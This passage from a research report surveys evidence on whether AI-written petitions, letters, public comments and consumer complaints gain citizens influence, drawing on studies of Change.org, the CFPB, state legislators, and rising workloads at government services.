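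The duty also favors some commenters over others. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63% of industry claims are mainly about economic costs and benefits, and 67% of law firms' claims are about legal questions. Agencies have to address both kinds of argument. Individuals write about a wide range of concerns, and an agency can more easily set aside a comment that only expresses a value. The models' tendency toward procedural arguments could therefore help some citizens. A tenant whose letter identifies a contradiction in a rule has a better claim to an answer than one who writes only that the rule is unfair. But the agency may learn less from her letter if it leaves out her experience.

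Agencies that rely on AI take a legal risk because the law requires them to give reasons for their decisions. Former federal officials quoted in SEJ's excerpt warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI. The excerpt also cites Hans van Oostrom of the University of Florida, who says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, also warn that greater efficiency may mean less transparency.

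The risk depends on the task. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agencies should consider what kinds of errors a model tends to make, how likely they are in a given use and how serious they would be. Staff who use AI to group identical form letters can still read one of each and write their own reasons, but if they let it decide which comments are significant, they may never learn about the ones it missed.

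Courts protect commenters only if someone sues, and a lawsuit costs money and usually takes longer than the rule takes to go into effect. Many of the Trump administration's deregulatory tactics take legal effect immediately, before courts can review them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). A trade association can more easily afford to sue over an ignored comment than a tenant can.

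### Whether human readers would lose fewer views

Defenders of these tools reply that human summaries lose views too. Human analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport recommends using 100 to 200 responses. If one response in a hundred mentions a problem, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. In very large consultations, some government teams don't analyze every response, whereas CAT processes them all. Human readers also disagree. In an earlier Consult evaluation, two reviewers gave the same response exactly the same themes only 62% of the time.

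The reply is convincing for labeling. On questions where the transport department had several people label the same responses, CAT's labels generally matched theirs at least as well as their labels matched each other's. Consult's results on the water consultation also support the reply.

There is much less evidence about the choice of themes and the final summary. In the study of minority opinions, participants answered questions about their own views, but the study included no summaries written by humans. Tessler's study compared AI with human mediators, but it measured how widely people agreed with a statement rather than how many of their views the statement covered.

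CAT found 75% of the human researchers' themes. A second team of researchers might have found more or fewer, but the transport department found no study in which two human teams had separately drawn up themes from the same responses. Half of the themes on CAT's list matched none of the researchers' themes. Some may have been views that the researchers overlooked, while others may have been trivial or invented. The test counted all of them as errors, so it could not have shown that CAT had found views the researchers missed.

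## Field studies of whether AI-written petitions, letters and complaints get results

Officials may receive a citizen's view intact and still not grant the request. To study whether AI helps people get what they ask for, researchers have tracked the outcomes of real online petitions, letters to legislators and complaints about financial firms. The results differed: an AI tool improved the writing of petitions but did not win them more support, while people who used AI to write complaints about financial firms were more likely to get a refund or some other remedy.

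### The AI tool on Change.org

Change.org is the largest online petition service. Its petitions depend on attracting enough signatures and press coverage to put pressure on someone, because it cannot promise petitioners a hearing as the British and Scottish parliaments can. In 2023, it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a full petition from a short description of a cause.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses the staggered release of Change.org's AI tool. After testing it on some users for six months, Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada access on October 2, 2023. Australians did not get it until late December. For those eleven weeks, Australia therefore gives an idea of what would have happened in the other three countries without the tool.

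The team collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main comparison, a difference-in-differences analysis, uses 279,131 English-language petitions from the four countries, posted either in the 65 weeks before testing began or in the 11 weeks after the full launch. Petitions in Australia had followed similar trends to those in the other three countries before the tool existed, as the method requires.

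The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Titles had mostly used short verbs such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more common. Petitions from the same week and country also became 23% more similar on average, as measured by software that converts each petition into numbers representing its meaning.

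Independent raters scored 417 petitions on a five-point scale and gave those from after the launch about 0.7 points more for both writing quality and persuasiveness. This comparison did not use Australia as a control, so something other than the launch may have contributed to the increase.

Support for petitions did not improve. Before the tool was introduced, 35% of petitions received a comment within 30 days and 39% reached ten signatures. Only people who have signed can comment, so a comment signals strong support. Relative to Australia, the share with a comment fell by 2.5 percentage points, though plausible values for the true effect range from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The share with ten signatures also fell, and chance would not easily explain the drop. On civic topics, such as the environment, community planning and public safety, both measures fell significantly.

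These figures measure the effect of having access to the tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it. By the last week of the comparison, the team's detection software classified 68% of petitions as AI-written in the countries with the tool and 28% in Australia, where some people were presumably using ChatGPT. Because the gap is 40 points, the comparison captures only about 40% of AI's effect on a petition written with it. Even the top of the plausible range, a rise of 1.3 points, would mean a gain of only about 3 points for each AI-written petition.

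The tool did not bring in more writers either. The number of people writing petitions stayed within the range that a statistical model had forecast from earlier trends. This counts against the optimists' expectation that easier writing will draw in people who have kept quiet. However, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year, and most people who open a petition page probably already have a cause in mind. An invitation to write might do more for people who have never thought of starting a petition, as it did in Uganda when interviewers asked people to text their MP.

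The share of petitions in the study that named a decision-maker fell from 21% before the tool was introduced to 11% after it. This drop may matter more for real influence than the study's more noticed findings, because even a well-written petition has little chance of changing a decision if it isn't addressed to anyone who could make it. Corpus and colleagues list the drop only as a background statistic, and a change in the site's design could explain it.

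### People who petitioned before and after

A new tool might attract less skilled writers, which would hide any benefit to the people who used it. To check this, Corpus and colleagues followed 4,611 people in the three countries with early access who had written at least two petitions, six months or more apart. Some wrote both petitions before the tool existed, some had access only for the second, and some had access for both.

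| Access to the AI tool | Change in length, first to second petition | Change in the odds of a comment | Plausible range for the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither petition | +6%* | −17%* | −35% to +5% |
| Second petition only | +39% | −25% | −36% to −12% |
| Both petitions | +7%* | −34% | −51% to −11% |

*Could easily be due to chance.

Among people who gained access to AI between their two petitions, the odds of a comment were 25% lower the second time. The share with a comment fell by less, from 40.5% to 35.7%. Corpus and colleagues conclude that access to AI is associated with worse outcomes for repeat writers.

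The results for the other two groups give good reason to doubt that the tool caused the drop. If it had, the people who gained the tool should have done clearly worse than those whose access stayed the same. Only the group that gained the tool had a large increase in petition length, as expected if the tool affected length. But the drop in comments was largest among people who had AI both times, and the plausible ranges for all three groups overlap.

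Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, which the researchers accept for part of the decline. People whose first petition went well are probably more likely to write another, and the second then tends to do about as well as an average petition. The repeat writers' results still make it unlikely that an influx of poor writers hid a large benefit. Among writers whose first petition got no comments, those with access to AI also did no better the second time than those without it.

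### Why better writing did not bring more support

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the tool improved the style of petitions but not their substance. A model with only a short description of the cause cannot add that two children were hit at a particular crossing last winter, and such a detail may be what moves a neighbor to sign. Petition titles also became slightly less concrete after the launch, which fits this explanation.

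Readers may also have suspected AI and trusted the petitions less. Change.org did not tell readers that a petition might be AI-written, which makes this less likely, but the style may have revealed it. Readers have seen far more AI-written text since 2023, so suspicion could matter more now.

The third explanation is that people who get a petition from a short prompt may not feel that it is theirs, and may do less to promote it. Few people seem to browse Change.org for causes to support, and most signers probably come through friends, social media or the news. If writers share their petitions less, better text will not make up for it. Corpus and colleagues suggest requiring people to write more themselves or edit the draft. Change.org could test the explanation by asking a random half of its users to do so and checking whether they share their petitions more.

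Competition among petitions could explain why support failed to rise without any of the three. If people in a country sign about the same number of petitions each month, improving every petition leaves the average number of signatures per petition unchanged. Individual writers who used AI could still have benefited while others lost out, as happened among job applicants on Freelancer.com. The study can't rule this out because it compares countries rather than AI users with non-users.

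The ratings suggest that persuasive writing also came to matter less. Before the launch, petitions that raters scored one point higher for persuasiveness had 2.4 times the odds of getting a comment, compared with about 1.2 times afterward. The sample is small, but Galdin and Silbert found a similar change when well-fitted job proposals became easy to produce.

The study's thresholds of ten signatures and one comment are also very low, and reaching them changes no decision. Corpus and colleagues chose them because a petition that falls short of them is unlikely to achieve anything more. Petition writers can declare victory themselves, but only 1.4% did, some without a single signature. The main analysis depends on one comparison country, although further tests that added New Zealand and India gave similar results.

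The tool also used a model from 2023. Newer models write better, but poor writing does not seem to have held these petitions back. A current AI agent that found the responsible official and helped contact local groups might achieve more. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer choose to start a petition without the AI tool.

### Whether contact changes legislators' votes

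Letters differ from petitions because one letter may be enough if the right person reads it. Whether AI-written letters work depends partly on whether any contact from constituents changes what legislators do.

The best evidence comes from Michigan in 2011, where a coalition was campaigning for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. For Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2014), a consulting firm phoned constituents of randomly chosen state legislators, described the bill, and immediately connected those willing to ask for a yes vote to their legislator's office. Each chosen legislator was meant to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, while a control group received none. Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

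More calls did not produce a larger effect. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a few calls can be enough. He expects smaller effects on well-publicized issues where the parties have clear positions. His earlier experiment with e-mails to New Hampshire legislators also found a substantial effect.

The Michigan callers made very little effort, since the firm found them, explained the bill and put them through to their legislators. If legislators responded only to effort, the calls should have had little effect, unless the legislators didn't realize how little effort was involved. The calls did show that real voters in the district supported the bill, and a constituent's AI-written letter can show the same thing. The experiment is less encouraging about what citizens can achieve alone, because an organized coalition chose the issue and arranged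 the calls.

Accurate information about what constituents want can also change votes. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. In this case, legislators had been misjudging what the public wanted more than ignoring it. If AI-written letters make the mail a worse guide to opinion, the same legislators could become less responsive even if they care just as much about their constituents.

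These experiments do not show that citizens have more influence than professional lobbyists, although lobbyists' influence is also hard to demonstrate. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Lobbyists may gain more from years-long relationships, which short experiments cannot easily reproduce.

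### AI-written letters to state legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment that the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, to test whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters differently from human-written ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers used these letters to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 e-mails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators across the United States.

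The offices replied to the AI-written e-mails almost as often as to the students' e-mails, with an overall difference of about two percentage points. On guns and health care, reply rates were practically the same. On education, they were slightly higher for the AI-written e-mails, although that could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they were about four points lower for the AI-written e-mails.

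Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer a message that looked robotic, so similar reply rates meant that the AI letters were nearly as credible as the students' letters. But a reply takes an office little effort and does not show that anyone reconsidered a vote. The comparison also makes the AI letters look better because none of the letters came from a real constituent with a real problem. An office might have answered such a person much more often than it answered either the students or GPT-3.

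When the researchers told the legislators about the experiment, some replied with the clues that had made them suspicious. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, some legislators ignored e-mails that did not say the writer lived in the district, and others ignored e-mails from names they did not recognize. A legislator from a less affluent district said that constituents there "write like they talk", so the formal letters looked like spam or mail from elsewhere. One letter by GPT-3 described its fictional writer, Rebecca Johnson, as a single father.

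Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, and can write informally if asked. A campaign that invents its letter writers would find it harder to fake a local connection, at least in a small district where the legislator knows many people. In a large district, an office would have to check names and addresses to spot invented writers. A real constituent can still give these legislators the details they were looking for if her AI draft leaves in her street, her own experience and her usual way of speaking.

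A few calls changed votes in Michigan, and few legislators could tell GPT-3's letters from the students'. Together, these results also suggest a risk that someone could change votes on an obscure bill by inventing a few constituents, although none of the experiments tested this.

The 2020 e-mails went to people who had little reason to expect AI. An office that now suspects AI might answer less often, even when a real constituent wrote the letter. The experiment planned by Schiff and colleagues would not test this, because it concerns people who write to politicians, not the offices that answer them. Researchers could test it by sending the same letter with and without signs of AI use, together with proof that the writer lives in the district. If the proof removed any difference in replies, offices would be worried mainly about invented people. If a difference remained, they would also be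 discounting real constituents for using AI.

### Complaints about financial firms

The strongest evidence that AI helps people get results comes from complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that publishes consumers' complaints along with the firms' responses. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analyzed 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024, using detection software to identify those very likely written by AI.

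After the release of ChatGPT, firms gave relief, monetary or otherwise, in 49.3% of the complaints that were likely AI-written and 39.9% of those that were likely human-written. This raw gap could reflect differences between the people or their cases. For example, people who use AI may also keep better records.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether someone uses AI but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They chose two that predicted AI use: the share of households in each ZIP code with Internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. After accounting for income, education, the complaint's type and subject, and other factors, they estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4.9 to 8.9.

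This estimate is wrong if people in these ZIP codes were more likely to get relief for some other reason. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints filed before ChatGPT's release and found no link between either factor and relief. A long-standing difference between areas is therefore unlikely, but something new, such as a campaign after 2022 that helped immigrants file complaints, could still explain the result.

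Detection errors are another source of uncertainty. Shin and colleagues classified up to 9.8% of a month's complaints as AI-written, whereas *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated 17.7% in the same database by August 2024. Part of the difference comes from Shin and colleagues' strict cutoff and the later date of the second estimate. If some AI users were counted in the human group, the raw difference in relief between the groups would understate the benefit of using AI.

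The researchers also ran three experiments with a total of 1,010 people, who imagined handling complaints and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to offer money. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. In the first experiment, editing raised the ratings by 0.31 points. The effect was almost the same in the second, where the participants had experience in finance. It fell to 0.17 points in the third, where the edited and original complaints were equally long.

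These effects are substantial. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored about half a point higher than those that had not, and editing alone closed between a third and three-fifths of that gap. Firms may be harder to persuade than the participants, who were not spending a firm's money.

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer". Early use was highest in areas where many people speak another language at home, and their model implies that the people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. They inferred this from a statistical pattern because they could not observe how the same people would have done without AI. This is still better evidence that AI helps disadvantaged people than anything in the Change.org study, where writers who had failed before gained nothing.

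Complaining about a bank is also only distantly related to political participation. The firm decides the outcome, so a successful complaint is not real influence over officials as defined here, and refunding a customer's fee does not change the rule that allowed the fee. The closest political equivalents are requests for an official to decide one person's case, such as an appeal against the loss of a benefit. The CFPB's public data do not show which complaints came from the same person, so researchers cannot check whether people who won relief complained again, as FixMyStreet users did after a repair.

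### Individual claims and contests for attention

The difference between petitions and complaints makes sense if one person's success in a complaint does not reduce another's. Suppose a bank receives 100 complaints and would settle 50 of them if its staff understood them, but ten of those 50 are too muddled to follow. If AI makes all the complaints clear, the bank settles 50 instead of 40. Now suppose that people in a town sign petitions 1,000 times a month, and there are 100 petitions. If AI improves every petition but people sign no more often, the average petition still gets ten signatures. (All these numbers are invented.)

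Complaint handlers and petition readers also have different tasks. A complaint handler has to deal with each case and relies heavily on the written account, so clearer writing can reveal a valid claim. People are free to ignore a petition, which needs many of them to care about the cause and pass it on, and better writing does little to bring that about.

Facts could become even more important if AI also decides the complaints. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite complaints from the CFPB database in 36 styles each, to sound like people of different ages, places, education levels and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, another remedy or nothing. Older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but the share awarded money never differed by more than half a percentage point. Changes in relevant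 facts, such as a documented bank error, affected the decisions 49 to 387 times more than changes in style.

If human handlers favor polished writing and AI systems respond mostly to facts, a drafting tool should do more than polish. It could prompt the customer for what she lost, when it happened and what proof she has. It would also have to preserve her facts. Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewrites, which were meant to keep every fact. One flagged 3.3% of them, and the other 11.7%, as changing a fact that could affect the remedy. Good facts don't guarantee a consistent decision either, since two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

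The contrast between petitions and complaints may come partly from how researchers measured success. Shin and colleagues compared complaints written with and without AI, while Corpus and colleagues compared whole countries. If firms set aside a fixed amount for settlements, AI users might have received more only because other customers received less, and the complaint study would still have found a benefit. The advantage could also shrink as polished complaints become common. To find out whether AI helps customers overall or only shifts relief from some to others, researchers would have to check whether the share of all complaints that win relief rises as AI use spreads, with the mix of cases held constant.

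Many political requests make a claim and also compete with other requests. A resident who reports a broken streetlight makes a claim the council can check, but she also competes with other residents for the repair budget. The engineer's comment on the crane rule is closer to a pure claim, since it doesn't need other people's support. On this reasoning, AI should help most when a citizen has a specific fact to report and an official has a duty to consider it.

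### A randomized trial of AI-assisted proposals in Italy

A trial in Italy should provide better evidence on contests for attention, because it randomly assigned AI help to individuals. The trial uses Le Primarie delle Idee ("the primaries of ideas"), an online platform launched in April 2026 where registered users propose policies and support, discuss and vote on one another's proposals. Galasso and colleagues registered the trial, which has four randomized parts, in June 2026 (*Prompting Democracy*).

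| What the researchers varied | Versions | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| How people write a proposal | With an AI assistant, or alone with a template | Quality, support from other users, variety of ideas, hostile language |
| How the assistant works | Fixed sequence of steps, or open conversation | Quality, and whether the conversation covers trade-offs and practical limits |
| Whether readers see how someone wrote a proposal | Label shown or hidden | Support, comments, shares, attendance at events |
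| Advice before the final vote | None, advice close to the user's earlier activity, or advice outside it | Whether people vote, what they choose and whether they read about it |

The first three parts ran from June 25 to September 20, and the final vote took place from October 2 to 6. The researchers assigned users to write their proposals either with AI or alone, but users could switch. The main analysis will therefore compare the two groups as assigned, including people who switched. This avoids comparing the kind of person who chooses AI with the kind who doesn't, but it will understate the effect of AI if many people switched.

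The registration, last updated on October 13, 2026, contains no results, and the researchers had not yet received the data. They calculated they would need about 614 people in each group to detect a modest effect of AI help on the people assigned to it. The number who took part depends on how popular the platform was.

The labels will allow a direct test of the suspicion that may have hurt AI-written petitions on Change.org. If AI-assisted proposals attract less support when readers can see the label, readers are penalizing the use of AI itself. If the label makes no difference and these proposals still do no better, the more likely explanations are weak substance or a lack of commitment from their writers. Comparing the two kinds of assistant could then show whether guiding people through trade-offs and practical limits improves the substance.

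Two features of the design will make the results harder to interpret. AI models will score the quality of the proposals and may give higher scores to writing that resembles their own. The proposals also compete for the top 50 places on the platform, so people who had AI help could do better by displacing people who did not. That would show a benefit to individuals, but it would not mean that the platform as a whole produced more support for citizens' ideas.

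The researchers also ask people what impact they expect their proposal to have, which is close to external efficacy. The registered outcomes do not include whether a party or government adopts any proposal, so the trial may show that AI makes people more hopeful about their influence, or more successful with other users, without showing that it changes policy.

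## Records of who uses AI to contact government and how officials cope

AI tools may help people write better complaints, but if more arrive than staff can read, officials must decide whose to read first. That choice affects who has real influence. Public bodies usually know how many requests they receive, but rarely who wrote them or whether AI helped.

### A search for services under strain

Agentic flooding is an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) introduced the term in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* and looked for examples in 12 countries. They count ordinary chatbots as AI agents, so a person who pastes a chatbot's letter into a web form can contribute to flooding.

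They divided government into 13 areas, from taxes and benefits to public consultations. For each area in each country, a language model with web search listed services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. One model then gathered evidence on each service while another criticized the result, and Schmitz made the final decision. A service counted only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and the public body or another reputable source had said AI was involved. Only 84 services in 11 countries, about 4% of the list, met all three conditions.

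Requests had become more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. A limit of one request per person would help with a rise in the number of requests, but not with longer ones. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, people had a chatbot write legal-sounding text and handled the rest themselves. Only about a quarter of the cases involved channels such as consultations and requests for public records. The others mostly involved courts, benefits and similar services, where people act on their own behalf.

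In 58 cases, officials themselves said AI was involved, and in the other 26 only outside sources said so. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But the team kept only cases in which someone had blamed AI, which weakens this argument. Officials in different countries also read similar news, and an overstretched agency may find AI a convenient explanation for its backlog. Only 25 cases included figures over time, and some of those had begun to rise before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The method can also miss real cases, since a short online form looks the same whether a person or a chatbot filled it in.

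Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Officials are probably more reliable about the complexity of complaints than about their number. They can see that a complaint is 40 pages long and cites a law that does not exist, but a rise in the number of complaints can have many causes.

### Three rising totals and one that fell

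Yearly totals from complaints bodies are firmer than officials' impressions, though they don't separate AI-written complaints from others.

| What people sent | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, England | Less than a sixth of the latest figure, five years before | More than 13,000 |
| Complaints about English councils to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | About 20,800 in 2024–25 | 27,625 in 2025–26 |
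| Complaints to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator | 1.6 million in 2023 | 6.6 million in 2025 |
| Letters from MPs and peers to the UK government | 206,515 in 2023 | 181,927 in 2025 |

The housing figure, from Property118's *Housing Ombudsman sets targets to tackle social housing complaints* (2026), covers a period that began well before ChatGPT was released. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) says most social landlords have transformed how they handle complaints over the last six years, under a code that is now law. A clearer procedure could have led more tenants to complain.

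AI is a somewhat more plausible explanation for the rise in complaints about councils. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports that the rise was the steepest in a decade and covered every service area. A failure in one service, such as special education, therefore cannot explain it, but a general decline in council services could. The total had already passed 20,000 for the first time the year before, the Ombudsman reported in 2025.

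Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have doubled every year since 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). The CFPB (2026) blames misuse of its system by "credit repair and other actors". Credit repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit records. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that complaints about credit records rose from 150,000 in 2019 to about 5 million in 2025, and that the CFPB sees many overlapping causes.

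A rough calculation suggests that AI was not the main cause of the increase, at least at first. The highest estimate above put the AI-written share of CFPB complaints at 17.7% in August 2024. If that share held for all of 2024, people used AI for about 570,000 of the year's 3.2 million complaints. Even if none of those would have been filed without AI, they would account for only about a third of the year's 1.6 million increase. The AI-written share may have grown since. Credit repair firms may also use AI, so the two explanations may overlap.

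Letters to ministers, by contrast, fell, although the comparison with 2023 exaggerates the drop because that year was a peak. Watts (2026), in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, notes that much of this mail starts with members of the public writing to their MPs. Any surge in MPs' inboxes has not yet reached ministers, perhaps because MPs' offices are dealing with more of it themselves.

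### What MPs' staff and councils say

There are no official figures on MPs' mail. Lilly (2026) explains in *Casework Crisis* that Parliament in effect treats MPs' offices as 650 small businesses and that nobody collects the data. The evidence that AI is filling MPs' inboxes therefore comes from what their staff say.

Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, draws on 18 months in an MP's office and cites a colleague in another office who estimates that half of the e-mails it receives contain AI-written text. This is one person's guess about one office, and few legislators spotted GPT-3's letters in the 2020 experiment. Davey also reports that staff in a 2026 survey estimated that e-mail volume had doubled in a year. According to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*, 64% of the survey's 627 respondents struggled to meet the job's demands on time.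 Davey says the share was below 50% a year earlier.

Much of the work Davey describes doesn't depend on AI. Campaign websites, which existed long before chatbots, let constituents send a ready-made e-mail with one click. Even when it used a bulk reply, the office spent hours answering messages that had each taken less than a minute to send.

Staff and MPs also describe pressures that began earlier. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, told Lilly that he opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150, and that "Covid changed everything". Estelle Warhurst, who has worked for MPs for more than 20 years and belongs to the group behind the survey, blames cuts to advice centers, which leave people with nowhere else to go. Lilly adds that people often don't know which public body is responsible for their problem, but everybody knows they have an MP. AI might make this worse if a chatbot drafts a letter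 to the MP about a pothole, or better if it explains that the council mends the roads.

Councils and other public bodies complain more about the length and quality of what they receive. They have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in most of the UK, about requests that are "very long, repetitive" and mixed with irrelevant comments. Some misquote the law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. One public body quoted in The MJ, a British local government magazine, says AI makes a growing number of complaints needlessly complex, which slows its work on all of them. The ICO thinks AI may explain why many authorities received more requests in 2025, but it bases this on what practitioners say.

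### Whether comment counts on US rules are unusual

Comments on proposed US federal rules would be a natural place to look for a surge, because most rulemaking agencies publish the comments on one website, regulations.gov. But in the summer of 2026, many news outlets reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, about three times the real number.

Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, explained the error. The site asked people who attached a file how many people or organizations it represented, and added whatever number they typed, up to 999,999, to the count of comments received. Haddad and Marcum tried this on a notice about wilderness land that had drawn 310 comments, and by the next day the count had passed one million.

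| Proposed rule or notice | Comments "received" | Comments published | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Someone inflated the count |
| Wilderness land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Haddad and Marcum's test |
| Maintenance of one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Someone inflated the count |
| Protection of rivers and wetlands | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency publishes one copy of identical letters |

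The figures come from *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated the Airbus count, but they can think of no other explanation. The two counts were close for most of a random sample of 300 proposed rules, so large distortions seem to be rare. The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4, 2026, but did not correct the old counts. Published comments can mislead too, because they do not show the size of a mass comment campaign, as in the last row.

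The number of published comments has grown. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found averages of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The early figures are rough because agencies joined the site gradually. Comments multiplied sixfold between the first two periods, before ChatGPT was released. Most of the third period also came before ChatGPT, so its average is weak evidence of AI's effect.

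A small number of rules attract most of the comments, and Marcum and Paine found that very large responses have become more frequent. Still, few rules draw 100,000 comments. The grants rule and a proposal on whom the census should count both did so recently. Earlier versions of both had drawn little attention, but the new ones were far more controversial. The grants rule would put political priorities ahead of scientific review, and the census proposal would leave undocumented immigrants out of the numbers that decide each state's seats in Congress. Organized opposition can explain both totals without AI. To detect an effect of AI, researchers would need to compare rules from before and after 2022, matched on how controversial they were and whether a group had campaigned on them.

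### Who gains a voice

If AI mainly helps people who already take part, more letters will not make participation more equal. Judging by council meetings, that group is small. *What does the public want their local government to hear?* (Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2025) covers every public comment from 259 council meetings in 15 Michigan cities in 2023. There were 1,559 comments, or about six per meeting, in cities with a median population of almost 16,000.

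Ge and colleagues studied what people said rather than who they were, but the research they review found that people who comment on housing differ starkly from other residents. It also found that the balance of opinion among these commenters can predict whether a city approves a housing project. That doesn't prove the commenters changed the outcome, but it gives other residents a reason to want to be heard.

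The political conversations that Zu collected don't record users' income, education or earlier participation, so nobody can directly check whether AI users resemble the people who speak at meetings. Their requests suggest that many of them have different goals from those speakers. In the largest collection, government services and public policy each made up 18.7% of political conversations, and elections only 4.8%. Longer conversations were more likely to be political, with 12.4% of those with 11 or more messages touching on politics, compared with 2.6% of those with a single message from the user. Zu takes this as a sign that people use chatbots to work through a problem rather than to look up one fact.

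Someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a benefits form may never have dealt with an official in writing before. If so, AI is giving new people a voice in decisions about their own cases. There is much less evidence that it is bringing them into policy decisions, where a few regular participants have the most practice. The Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, analyzed all 52,715 comments on five federal climate and energy rules and found a large gap between sophisticated "repeat players" and individuals who took part directly or through small community groups.

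Better evidence could come from WriteToThem, a British website where people enter their postcode to write to their representatives. The charity mySociety runs the site, and its *New report* (2025) separates requests for help with a personal problem from messages about policy. The charity's earlier work found differences between richer and poorer areas. If the share of policy messages from poor postcodes rose as AI spread, that would support the optimists, provided that poorer people in those areas wrote them.

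### The case that the new demand is legitimate

Officials tend to describe the surge in requests as a burden. Another view is that people always had good reason to make most of the new ones. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that AI removes friction that had been rationing many public services. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins likewise notes that complicated procedures have deterred people with legitimate grievances.

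According to the research that Schmitz and colleagues review, some governments know that their procedures deter people, and a few keep the procedures for that reason. The UK's benefits ministry bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so the budgets don't cover everyone who is entitled to a benefit. If AI helped all of those people claim, the government would have to find more money or cut the payments.

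The best figures in favor of this view concern housing. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* reports that it decided 7,082 complaints, 30% more than the year before, and upheld 71% of them. If all the additional complaints had been groundless, it would have had to uphold about 92% of the rest, which is unlikely, so at least some of the additional ones were probably justified. But the ombudsman decides many cases long after they arrive, and it may have decided more because it had more staff, so these figures are weak evidence about complaints written with AI.

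Other evidence is less favorable. Some German social courts received 55% more cases in 2025 and attributed most of the rise to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the people who sued had a better chance of winning. The CFPB's criticism of credit repair firms suggests that part of the growth in complaints it receives comes from businesses rather than wronged customers.

Complaints bodies could largely settle whether additional complaints are justified by publishing the total number of complaints and the share they uphold each year. If the number of complaints doubled and the upheld share stayed at 71%, the new complaints would be as justified as the old ones. If all the new ones were groundless, the share would fall to about 36%.

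Even justified requests can slow a service down for everyone, and they can cancel one another out. mySociety calls planning disputes "zero sum" because one side's success is the other's failure. When AI makes it easier both to support and to oppose a new block of flats, the council has more to read and neither side gains.

### Official responses and whom they shut out

Public bodies responded explicitly to AI in just over half of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, usually with modest measures such as guidance. In 14 cases they made requests harder to submit, and in 21 they introduced their own AI tools. Each response would deter or fail to reach different people.

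| Response | Example | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Australia considered charging for freedom-of-information requests | People with little money |
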